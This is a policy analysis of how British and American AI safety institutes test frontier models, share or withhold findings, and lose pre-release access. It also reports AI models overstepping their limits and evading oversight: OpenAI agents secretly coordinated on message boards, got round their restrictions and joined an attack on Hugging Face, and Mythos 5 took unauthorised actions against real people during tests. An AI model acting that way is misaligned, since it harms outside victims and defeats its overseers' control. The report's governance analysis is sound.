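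The institutes could also fail to hear about a model's capacity for political influence. The AI Action Plan calls for CAISI to look for "malign foreign influence" from the use of rival countries' AI systems, but CAISI's published priorities include no equivalent test for American models. CAISI might therefore have no reason to check whether an American model is exceptionally good at running a covert propaganda campaign. AISI's narrower scope since 2025 may leave a similar gap.

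### What a developer knows and what nobody has found

An institute may not know about a capability because the developer hasn't mentioned it or hasn't noticed it. Both happened at OpenAI in 2026. During several weeks of tests in May and June, AI models used a secret message board to coordinate and to discuss how to get access to the internet, according to ifeng. Staff shut the board down. In late July the models set up another messaging platform and got round their restrictions again, this time without anyone noticing.

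Government testers might have helped find what OpenAI hadn't noticed. If they had run several of these agents together and read their messages, they might have seen the models look for a new way to communicate. One of the best arguments for giving outside testers access is that they choose different tasks and don't share all of a company's assumptions.

OpenAI's staff already knew about the message board of May and June, so the simplest way for officials to find out was for someone at the company to tell them. OpenAI may have done so privately, but no published term of its agreements required it to. Testers given the same models in July could have spent weeks trying to rediscover what an engineer could have explained in an afternoon. They might also have failed and taken that as a sign that the models were safe.

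Testing can't uncover some of what a developer knows. A test measures what a model does now, under the testers' conditions. It doesn't reveal that the model broke out of the company's systems last month, that an earlier version behaved worse, or that the company is running a stronger model internally. Testers can ask about these things, and a good working relationship probably makes honest answers more likely, but the testers have to know enough to ask the right questions.

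A company may stay silent about a dangerous capability without meaning to deceive anyone. Its staff may think a result is a fluke, disagree about how serious it is, or want to finish investigating first. A company may also stay silent out of self-interest, because volunteering alarming news about its model gives the government grounds to seek a delay or restrictions, while a competitor that says nothing may avoid both.

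Officials can sometimes hear from the victims instead of the company. Hugging Face published its own count of the attacks in July, so the public didn't have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account. But a victim can report only the attacks it has detected. If a model shows a dangerous ability in a company's own tests and never gets out, the company's staff may be the only people who know.

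## Who is allowed to see the findings?

Government testers who find a dangerous ability in an unreleased model can't simply tell everyone it might affect. CAISI can share a finding with other federal agencies fairly easily, and with AISI under a 2024 agreement. But no published arrangement obliges either government to warn the other or a third country. The public learns a good deal about named American models from AISI but almost nothing from CAISI.

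Four things can stop a finding from being shared more widely: the confidentiality terms of the access agreement, trade-secret law, classification, and a political decision. A senior official may prefer to withhold a result even if it contains no commercial secrets and nobody has classified it.

### Other agencies at home

CAISI's main channel to the rest of the US government is the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. The institute set it up in November 2024 with members from the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. They included the NSA and several national laboratories, whose staff have knowledge of nuclear weapons and other dangers that a standards agency lacks. Officials from these agencies can take part in CAISI's tests, so some will know about a finding before anyone has written it up.

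An agency whose staff took no part in the testing may learn of the findings late or not at all. According to NIST, CAISI's mandate includes coordinating on methods and evaluations with the departments of Defence, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, but it doesn't specify who must receive the results or how soon. The Department of Agriculture, for example, has no published right to learn that a new model could help someone attack the food supply.

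Confidentiality terms can limit sharing even within the government. A developer may be willing to show its model's failures to weapons scientists, but not to an agency that regulates its business, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. The June 2026 executive order promises to protect confidential material and intellectual property. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's guide for companies, called these protections critical for developers who want to stop their models from spreading further.

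American officials also face a personal risk. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and some other confidential business information they learn through their work, unless another law authorises the disclosure. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. An official can usually find a lawful basis for telling another agency about a security risk, but one who is unsure has good reason to ask the developer first. Britain has no general equivalent, so a company there would rely mainly on its contract and the law of confidence, under which a court can forbid a disclosure or award damages.

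Officials can also classify a finding under Executive Order 13526 (2009) if the government owns, produces or controls the information and its release could damage national security. Readers then need a security clearance and a work-related reason to see it. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations but can also test in classified environments, and the NSA's process for measuring hacking ability is classified from the start. The developer can usually still publish its own results, because testing a model doesn't give the government control over what the company already knew.

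The people who most need a warning, such as a hospital's IT manager, rarely have a security clearance. Officials often write an unclassified version for them, with instructions on what to do but no explanation of how officials know about the threat. For part of this work, officials can also use GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where the government and companies collect and prioritise software flaws. The White House launched it on 14 July 2026, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the opening document in a nonprofit's lawsuit over the secrecy of the federal framework.

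GOLD EAGLE seems better suited to handling reports of specific flaws than reports of what a model can do. If a model finds a hole in a particular program, the clearinghouse can help get it repaired, but nothing published about the clearinghouse provides for a warning that the model will probably find hundreds more. Its information-sharing also appears to depend on liability protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Those protections lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and when Protect Democracy sued, they were due to expire again on 30 September 2026 unless Congress acted.

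In Britain, AISI can take a cyber finding to the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. British officials who leak damaging information about security, defence or international relations can commit an offence under the Official Secrets Act 1989. AISI also restricts each evaluation to named staff, which protects the developer but makes officials in other departments less likely to hear of a result by chance and see its importance.

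### The allied institute

The British and American institutes signed their agreement in April 2024. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists its aims as testing advanced models jointly, sharing research insights and access to models, and exchanging staff. Sharing insights could include warning the other institute about a finding, but the announcement doesn't require this. It also sets no deadline for sharing findings and no threshold for how serious they must be.

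CAISI needs the developer's cooperation to give British testers access to a closed model, but it holds its own test reports and could easily send them to the UK institute. Whether it is allowed to do so depends on its confidentiality terms with the developer, which are secret.

OpenAI and Anthropic could expect the UK's AISI to see some results, because the 2024 announcement said it would take part in the feedback. The May 2026 announcement didn't mention AISI, so CAISI may need separate consent before showing AISI results for models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI. Google DeepMind and Microsoft would probably find it awkward to refuse, since both have partnerships with AISI.

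The institutes' most recent published joint test avoided this problem because the model came from a Chinese company, Moonshot. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Other governments and companies therefore had a few days' notice of what the model could do before anyone could download it.

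On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. The institutes also gave the models 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

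The institutes had tested those American models with their safeguards disabled, and a developer might want to keep such results private. The text of the assessment reports them only as group averages, so readers learn how far ahead the American models are but not which of them is best at hacking. The two governments can therefore publish something useful about closed models without revealing any one company's results, at least when they have several models to average.

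Classified findings would be shared differently. Executive Order 13526 allows a US agency to pass another agency's classified information to a foreign government with the consent of the agency that produced it, or under a law or presidential direction. The two countries' signals intelligence agencies, the NSA and GCHQ, share intelligence under the 1946 UKUSA agreement. GCHQ could receive a result from the NSA's classified tests this way without most of AISI's staff ever seeing it. British officials normally couldn't pass the result on without American permission, and they could be prosecuted under the Official Secrets Act for leaking it.

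The federal framework of August 2026 may have made cooperation harder. Protect Democracy reads the June order as giving the US government up to 30 days of exclusive access before a developer can provide the model to anyone else. On that reading, AISI might have to wait until the American review was over. The order refers to release to "other trusted partners", which may or may not include an allied government. According to Conner, the framework's secrecy leaves it unclear whether sharing models with foreign governments is ruled out. The US government has already requested a delay to British access.

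### Other governments

Britain signed a similar agreement with Australia on 25 May 2026. Under this memorandum of understanding, AISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute will share information on what frontier models can do, including in cyber-attacks, and work together on research and good testing practice. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the agreement makes staff exchanges possible. The announcement mentions no duty to warn and doesn't say whether a developer must consent before AISI shares a finding about its model.

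AISI will often need the developer's consent to share a finding. If it has promised OpenAI to keep a result confidential, a later promise to Australia doesn't release it from that commitment. AISI could share its general view of how AI models' hacking abilities are developing, or a result it has already published. It would have to check its agreement with the company before sharing an unpublished result for a named, unreleased model.

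A wider group of countries cooperates through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The US departments of Commerce and State hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, when it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI said the new name reflects a shared commitment to rigorous, evidence-driven ways of understanding advanced AI.

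The network mostly works on testing methods. Ten countries took part in joint exercises, and Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* announced reports on testing models in different languages and on testing agents. According to UK AISI, members met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on good practice and open questions in measurement. This work should help a small country understand any warning it receives, but it doesn't deliver warnings, and a developer might well refuse to show ten governments a confidential result that it would show to one.

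None of the three arrangements, as their members have described them, obliges one state to warn another. Other fields do have such duties. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must notify the organisation within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency, whether or not the hospital or laboratory that found the disease consents.

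General international law might give other countries a weaker claim to a warning. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that Albania should have warned ships about a minefield in its waters. A lawyer could argue that a government that knows a company on its territory is about to release a dangerous hacking tool has a similar duty. But the mines were in a known place and threatened any ship that passed, while a model harms others only if somebody misuses it or it acts on its own. States also disagree about how far such duties apply to cyber-attacks. No country could safely rely on this argument to get a warning in time.

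### The public's right to ask

Both countries have freedom-of-information laws that let anyone request government records, and both laws have exemptions that fit AI test results well.

| Reason for refusing | US Freedom of Information Act | UK Freedom of Information Act 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Exemption 1: properly classified information | Section 24: information that officials must withhold to safeguard national security; section 23: information from or about the intelligence agencies |
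| Another law forbids release | Exemption 3 | Section 44 |
| Companies' secrets | Exemption 4: trade secrets and confidential commercial information | Section 43: trade secrets and information whose release would harm commercial interests; section 41: information that an outsider supplied in confidence |
| Internal advice | Exemption 5: deliberations, legal advice and presidential communications | Sections 35, 36 and 42: policy-making, frank advice and legal advice |
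| Foreign relations | No separate exemption, but officials can classify such information | Section 27: harm to foreign relations, and confidential information from another state |

A requester has somewhat more grounds for argument under British law. Under sections 24, 27 and 43, officials must weigh the public interest in releasing information against the reason for withholding it. A requester could argue that patients have a strong interest in knowing about a model that can break into hospital computer systems. Section 23, which would protect anything AISI received from GCHQ, has no such balancing test.

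The 2019 US Supreme Court decision *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* made Exemption 4 easier to use. The government no longer has to show that release would cause a company substantial competitive harm. The exemption applies if the company actually keeps the information private and the government has promised to do the same.

Exemption 4 in the US and section 41 in the UK protect confidential business information that the government obtained from someone else. A developer's account of its safeguards plainly qualifies, but a score that CAISI or AISI measured with its own test may not. Officials would then need another ground for withholding the score, such as national security. A US law also lets federal laboratories withhold, for up to five years, commercially valuable results they produce under a cooperative research agreement. NIST says CAISI has signed such an agreement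 with OpenMined, a nonprofit, but CAISI's agreements with developers may take a different form.

These exemptions mostly let officials refuse requests. An institute that wants to publish generally still can, unless a contract, secrecy law or classification forbids it. UK AISI often wants to publish, and it reported that some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen since testing began came in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The American public could therefore read a serious finding about Mythos Preview, a restricted American model, on a British government website.

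### The American dispute over publication

The dispute began with the announcement on 5 May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to government tests. Within a week, the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. On 11 May, Rozen of Reuters reported that the link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's site. That site had general information about the programme but lacked the details of the deal, according to TNW's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The agreements may have been unaffected, since deleting a page doesn't end a contract or a memorandum.

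On 9 June, a week after President Trump signed the executive order on advanced AI, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group of agencies work that CAISI was already doing, so the pause may have been partly about who was in charge.

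Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Budd (2026) argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported giving the NSA a role and asked only that CAISI publish "to the extent possible". His office released the letter four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

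CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's story. Either the pause had ended or it had never applied to Chinese models.

By then, the larger argument was about the framework for testing models before release. On 3 August, a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete but wouldn't say what was in it. The official added that although it was unclassified, that didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through it on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies. The word "baffling" came from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology.

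Protect Democracy, whose stated aim is to stop the United States from becoming more authoritarian, filed freedom-of-information requests on 7 August for the framework's text, the names of those taking part, the terms and the legal authority. It said it didn't want the classified tests or thresholds. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

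In its complaint, the group argues on practical as well as constitutional grounds. Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and a company that officials exclude can't find out why. Independent testers don't know whether the government checks for the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face in July, so they may duplicate its work or leave a gap. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) added a political reason in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The administration had already retaliated against AI companies that limited its use of their technology, so in the group's view it hadn't earned the public's blind trust.

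The government's first response came quickly, but almost all of the 132 pages that the White House science office had handed over by 15 September were greyed out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US Chief Technology Officer, were part of the discussion. On 15 September, the parties also told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework itself and the documents identifying trusted partners.

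On 30 October, ONCD replied for all four defendants that it had found 30 relevant records, with 60 pages in total, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement with the group in September. The government did have to supply an index that describes each record it withheld. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out what the index contains:

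- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5, for national security, other laws and internal advice.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, is the record that the government cites on its legal authority. It withheld this under Exemption 5.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. The government withheld them under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4, saying that the names came from companies' confidential customer lists.

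Even without the records, the index shows that the messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was already clearing organisations for early access more than a month before it finished the framework. The index lists no record of the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had asked for them.

The use of Exemption 1 is puzzling because it protects only classified information, and the official in August had implied that the framework was unclassified. Both could be true, since American rules allow officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, under stricter conditions than usual, and a mostly unclassified document may contain a few classified lines. In the second case, though, the government would normally release the rest, and it said it couldn't reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages. That is hard to believe when officials had already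 gone through the framework with a room full of companies, though a court might still accept it.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November, and the White House hadn't published the framework by early December. CAISI is publishing again, at least on some subjects. Since June, NIST has listed its assessments of three Chinese models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3), advice on preparing for AI incidents, and a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps people do dangerous things. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The May announcement is still missing from the list.

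The June order doesn't fully explain the lack of reports on American models. The last assessment of one in NIST's list is a joint test with Britain from 2024, so CAISI had published nothing comparable for well over a year before the order to pause. The confidentiality terms may be responsible, or CAISI may have followed the AI Action Plan's instruction to publish results on Chinese models. Ending the pause might therefore change little for readers interested in American models.

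### How much secrecy is justified?

A detailed record of a successful cyber-attack is close to a set of instructions. If CAISI published one before the software's maker fixed the flaw, criminals could use it without the model. It would be similarly risky to publish a working jailbreak, or a biology test that reveals which laboratory step gives terrorists the most trouble. Nobody in the American dispute has asked for this kind of material.

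Developers also need some assurance of privacy before they will be candid. A company that shows testers an unfinished model, explains its weak points and switches off its safeguards is giving them information that could bring it very bad publicity. As long as access is voluntary, a developer that gets such publicity can withhold its next model. This is probably the best argument for letting companies have a say over what the institutes publish, but it also shows a drawback of voluntary access, since the institutes have to keep some of their findings private to maintain it.

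Findings can also reveal ordinary commercial secrets, such as when a model will come out and how good it is, which rivals and investors would like to know. Protect Democracy noted that two leading companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and an official finding about a coming model could move the share price. Sharing the finding only with selected companies is also a problem, because their staff would then know something that other investors don't.

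Most of these worries concern details that a warning can leave out. Officials can say that a certain kind of system will soon be easier to break into and give a date by which defenders should act, without revealing the method, the model or the company. AISI's published results on Mythos Preview disclosed much more, including success rates, without explaining how to repeat an attack.

Companies can also be open about their findings, at least after an incident. About six weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published a 37-page report on what had gone wrong, according to Protect Democracy. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. From about 1,300 transcripts, they found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had invited the two nonprofits to investigate,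 which shows that a company can let outsiders publish a detailed and embarrassing account, though other developers may be less open.

A short warning has limits. If it is too vague, a hospital will ignore it, because every hospital already knows that hackers are getting better. If it names the type of software at risk, attackers learn where to look. And repeated warnings about abilities that nobody then misuses will make people less likely to act on the next one. But officials have to make the same judgments about ordinary cyber threats, and they still issue warnings.

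Keeping the framework secret is harder to justify than keeping a finding secret, because the rules for taking part wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack. The names of trusted partners are a partial exception, because a firm with early access to a powerful hacking model would be an attractive target for spies. The government could keep those names secret and still publish how it chooses partners.

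### An invented example

Suppose an American developer called Northfield plans to release a model called Larch on 1 June, and lets CAISI test it without safeguards from 1 May. By 8 May, Larch has broken into a simulated hospital network in 6 of 20 attempts. It did so through a previously unknown flaw in a file-transfer program that hospitals use in many countries, including Britain, Australia and Peru.

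The table shows whose permission CAISI would probably need to pass on each item. The terms of the agreements are secret, so a particular agreement might be stricter or looser.

| What CAISI could share | How it would help a foreign government | Whose permission CAISI would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| A general warning that names no model or company | Hospitals could restrict outside access, check their backups and prepare for an urgent update | CAISI's leadership and probably the White House; also Northfield, if its terms cover conclusions drawn from tests |
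| Larch's name, score and release date | Officials could judge how serious the threat is and when it will arrive | Northfield, as well as the US officials |
| The flaw in the file-transfer program | Technicians could block this particular attack | The US officials who decide whether to disclose software flaws; the program's maker should hear first so that it can write a repair |
| The record of a successful attack | A few specialists could learn to detect similar attacks | Northfield, and the NSA if the test used its classified material |
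| Access to Larch | The foreign government could run its own tests | Northfield, though the US government might object |

The third row concerns a flaw that belongs to neither CAISI nor Northfield. When an American agency learns of an unknown flaw, officials from several agencies can decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret for spying. GCHQ runs a similar process in Britain. Officials in both countries usually favour disclosure, and the case for it would be strong if the flaw endangered hospitals. But a foreign government can't count on hearing about the flaw while they decide.

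CAISI could use the 2024 agreement to inform Britain. The general warning might need only two sentences: "A new AI tool may soon make it much easier to break into hospital networks. Before 1 June, restrict outside access to file-transfer systems and prepare to install urgent updates." This reveals no commercial secret, except perhaps to a reader who can guess which company plans a release that day. CAISI could hide the release date by giving an earlier one in the warning.

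If AISI then wanted to tell Australia, it would normally ask CAISI first, since the finding is American. The agreement between Britain and Australia doesn't remove that obligation. Peru is not part of either agreement and has no right to complain if nobody warns it. CISA could still send the warning to Peru's cyber-incident team, or an embassy could deliver it.

How long it takes to get permission matters as much as getting it. If CAISI asked Northfield, the White House and the NSA one after another, starting on 8 May, and each took a week to reply, it would warn hospitals on 29 May, three days before Larch's release. If it asked all three on 8 May, it could warn hospitals on 15 May, 17 days before the release.

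Northfield might refuse, perhaps because it feared that customers would hear about the test. CAISI's lawyers might then need days to decide whether its terms allowed the general warning anyway. The two sides could instead agree before any test that CAISI may warn other governments at once, without asking, as long as it leaves out the company, the model and the method.

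## What happens when a developer does not give access?

If a developer does not give AISI or CAISI access to a model, the institute has no known legal way to get it. AISI has faced this problem twice. In 2024, several companies had not yet let it test their models before release. In September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access, most likely because the US government had asked the company to wait.

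### The dispute of 2024

In April 2024, Politico cited four people close to the matter in reporting that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and that neither had let AISI test them first. Anthropic had released new models in March, also without a pre-release test by AISI. Its co-founder Jack Clark said the company was working with AISI on how governments might do such testing, but called the idea "very difficult to implement".

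Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected on different grounds, arguing that companies couldn't satisfy separate demands in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. His concern is fair, since a developer could lose months if ten governments each wanted a few weeks alone with its model. But the American institute was a weak alternative at the time because it had not yet signed an agreement with any developer.

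People also disagreed about whether the companies had broken a promise. Some said they had, because the British government had presented the Bletchley Park summit as having produced an agreement on testing. Sceptics replied that the published summary did not commit any company to submit its future models, and that the wording seemed designed to avoid doing so.

The sceptics were right about the text. The companies' earlier pledge of "priority access" for Britain's taskforce is better evidence of a promise, but a company could keep that pledge by giving AISI priority over other outsiders after release. So the companies probably broke no clear commitment, though they did less than ministers had led the public to expect.

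Access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models was delayed, but later that year both companies let the British and American institutes test a model before release. Outsiders still don't know whether Meta did the same, because the government declined to say when a parliamentarian asked in January 2026.

### Mythos 5.1 and the American request

AISI appeared to have secure access in April 2026. It was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

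On 1 September, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that the two differ only in their safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, went only to approved organisations, all of them American. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to include more "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible" (quoted in Jones, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026).

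Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested before launch. So AISI had early access to one of that week's two major new models.

The Financial Times first reported, about a week after Mythos 5.1's release, that Anthropic had not given AISI access to the model before launch. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the FT wrote that Anthropic had given comparable American organisations access, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. The FT called it the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch. That can only be true of the period since pre-release testing became normal, because Anthropic and others released models without it in early 2024.

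The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. The Cabinet Office pointed to the test of Astra and said AISI continued to work closely with the company. In the same week, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks, but it didn't get access to Mythos 5.1 either.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that ONCD, the White House's cybersecurity office, had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists those three models as the ones affected.

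A senior administration official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model" and said one reason was that the companies were American. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Both companies declined to comment.

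On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House. Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the change followed private lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister, and also covered Google DeepMind. Neither government is known to have published the request or its withdrawal, so outsiders don't know exactly what the companies had to do or whether the US attached conditions to the reversal.

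### Was it a refusal?

On the day of a release, AISI may know only that it hasn't received the model. The developer may have refused to share it, may be following a request from its own government, or may plan to send it later. Officials need to know the reason before they can choose a response. If the developer has refused, they could try to persuade it or ask Parliament to compel it. If it is following its government's request, they have to negotiate with that government. If the developer is only late, they may only need to agree on an earlier date next time.

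Press accounts of the autumn dispute don't settle the question, because they describe the same events differently. Kelly wrote that Anthropic had "declined" to submit a model, Stan wrote that the White House had "asked" the companies to wait, and Butcher, summarising the Telegraph, wrote that the White House had "ordered" them to stop sharing.

The evidence mostly suggests that Anthropic was following the US government's wishes on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said in its launch statement that it was working with the government on who else could have the model. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to ONCD's request, and the Telegraph directly blamed the White House for the restriction. The government had been involved in such decisions for some time. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration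 was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

However, three facts don't fit this explanation neatly:

- Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a US government review, and yet AISI was able to test it. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, asked why Mythos 5.1 was different.
- OpenAI let AISI test Astra before launch that same week, even though it had rated the model's hacking ability as "Critical".
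- Butcher dates the White House's order to September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on the first day of that month, so an order that caused it to leave AISI out probably came earlier.

Anthropic's own caution may have contributed. In July, Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions against real people during AISI's cyber tests. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring, Ticong reported. It might reasonably have hesitated to send the same testers a stronger model with fewer safeguards. It might also have resented the publicity, but there is no public evidence that it was punishing AISI. The two organisations were still cooperating on the incident in October, according to Anthropic's own assessment.

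The American official's claim of a consistent policy is also hard to reconcile with AISI's brief access to GPT-6 Astra. The US may have finished reviewing the model early enough for AISI to examine it too, OpenAI may have shared it before ONCD made its request, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official suggested. Any of these would explain why AISI's access was brief, but so would a developer's ordinary schedule.

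There is less evidence about the models launched on 22 September. There is good reason to believe that ONCD asked both companies to hold back new models, since a British official confirmed the report. Politico's account suggests that Anthropic complied, which would cover Opus 5.5. For GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the reports establish that OpenAI received a request but not that it complied.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? | Most likely explanation |
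|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | Anthropic followed a US request, perhaps partly out of its own caution |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | OpenAI gave access |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not | Anthropic followed a US request |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | The US asked OpenAI to wait, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it did |
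| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Yes | Anthropic gave access after the reported reversal |

None of these cases is clearly a developer's refusal. But no public document suggests that ONCD's request was legally binding, so following it was apparently still a choice. Anthropic may have felt it had little choice, since the US had temporarily used export controls against two of its models in June.

### When a delay has the effect of a refusal

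ONCD reportedly asked for a delay, not a permanent ban. Whether the delay mattered depended on how it fitted with the release date.

If a developer finishes a model 40 days before its planned release and the American review takes 30 days, AISI has 10 days left for its own tests. That is enough for its quickest automatic tests, but not for its most thorough ones. If the developer finishes the model only 30 days before release, the American review takes up all of the time, and AISI can't test the model before launch even though the US has not refused Britain anything in principle.

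The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time, as they did in 2024. The security argument for testing one after the other is that each new recipient of a powerful hacking model is another place someone could steal it from. A government that finds a dangerous ability may also want to fix its own networks before more people learn about the ability. AISI's July incident gave American officials another reason to be careful, although the official who spoke to Politico didn't mention it.

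These arguments are strongest for a version that has few safeguards and that nobody outside the developer has seen. They are weaker once American companies are using the model, as they were with Mythos 5.1 from 1 September, and weaker still once it is on public sale. The policy also means that British hospitals and banks prepare later than American ones, although attackers can reach both over the internet.

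### How long did the gap last?

AISI got access to Mythos 5.1 about six to seven and a half weeks after its release, if it got the model only after the reversal. Anthropic released the model on 1 September, and the Telegraph reported the reversal 40 days later. On 23 October, 52 days after the release, AISI published an investigation that included Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so it evidently had both by then. The exact dates of access aren't public, and AISI could have received Mythos 5.1 before the reversal became known.

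Those October results measured how often the models attacked outsiders in simulations. AISI had measured Mythos Preview's maximum hacking ability in April, but the October results did not include that measurement for Mythos 5.1.

AISI couldn't have done all of its usual work in September even with full access, because most of its testing was still on hold after the July incident. So it probably lost less work from the lack of access than it would appear from the dates, at least on hacking. With access, it could still have studied the model's safeguards and written reasoning, as it did with Astra.

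Access had returned by the next major release. AISI's December post on monitoring covers a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model's successor. The Next Web had suggested in September that Anthropic's next launch would show whether the company had made a single exception or adopted a policy. The launch of Opus 5.5, which came first, made it look like a policy, but AISI's access to Mythos 5.2 suggests that the policy was temporary.

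Neither company is known to have faced legal consequences. Anthropic broke no British law by keeping Mythos 5.1 from AISI, and none of the press accounts mentions a fine, an investigation or a lost contract. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for compulsory testing. The government was considering a narrower change. In October, Narayan was preparing amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches, according to Butcher. But those rules apply to companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power and water, and wouldn't require a developer to show AISI anything.

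### Testing the model after release

An institute that does not get access to a model before release can still test it afterwards. It may learn just as much about what the model can do, but the developer has less opportunity to act on the results. Ticong noted that AISI had previously received Anthropic's models at several stages of development, when the company could still change its safeguards before launch. After launch, a developer can still strengthen a filter, but users may already have found its weaknesses.

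Mythos 5.1 shows another problem with waiting. AISI could have used Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, like any other customer. But the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers when a filter flags a cyber request to Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on both models. All of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability consistently triggered the filters, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 would perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks and didn't report separate scores for it.

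An AISI tester with an ordinary account would therefore have measured the wrong model. The result would show fairly well what a criminal could get from Fable 5.1 while the filters worked, but not what the model could do if someone bypassed them, stole the weights or misused an approved account.

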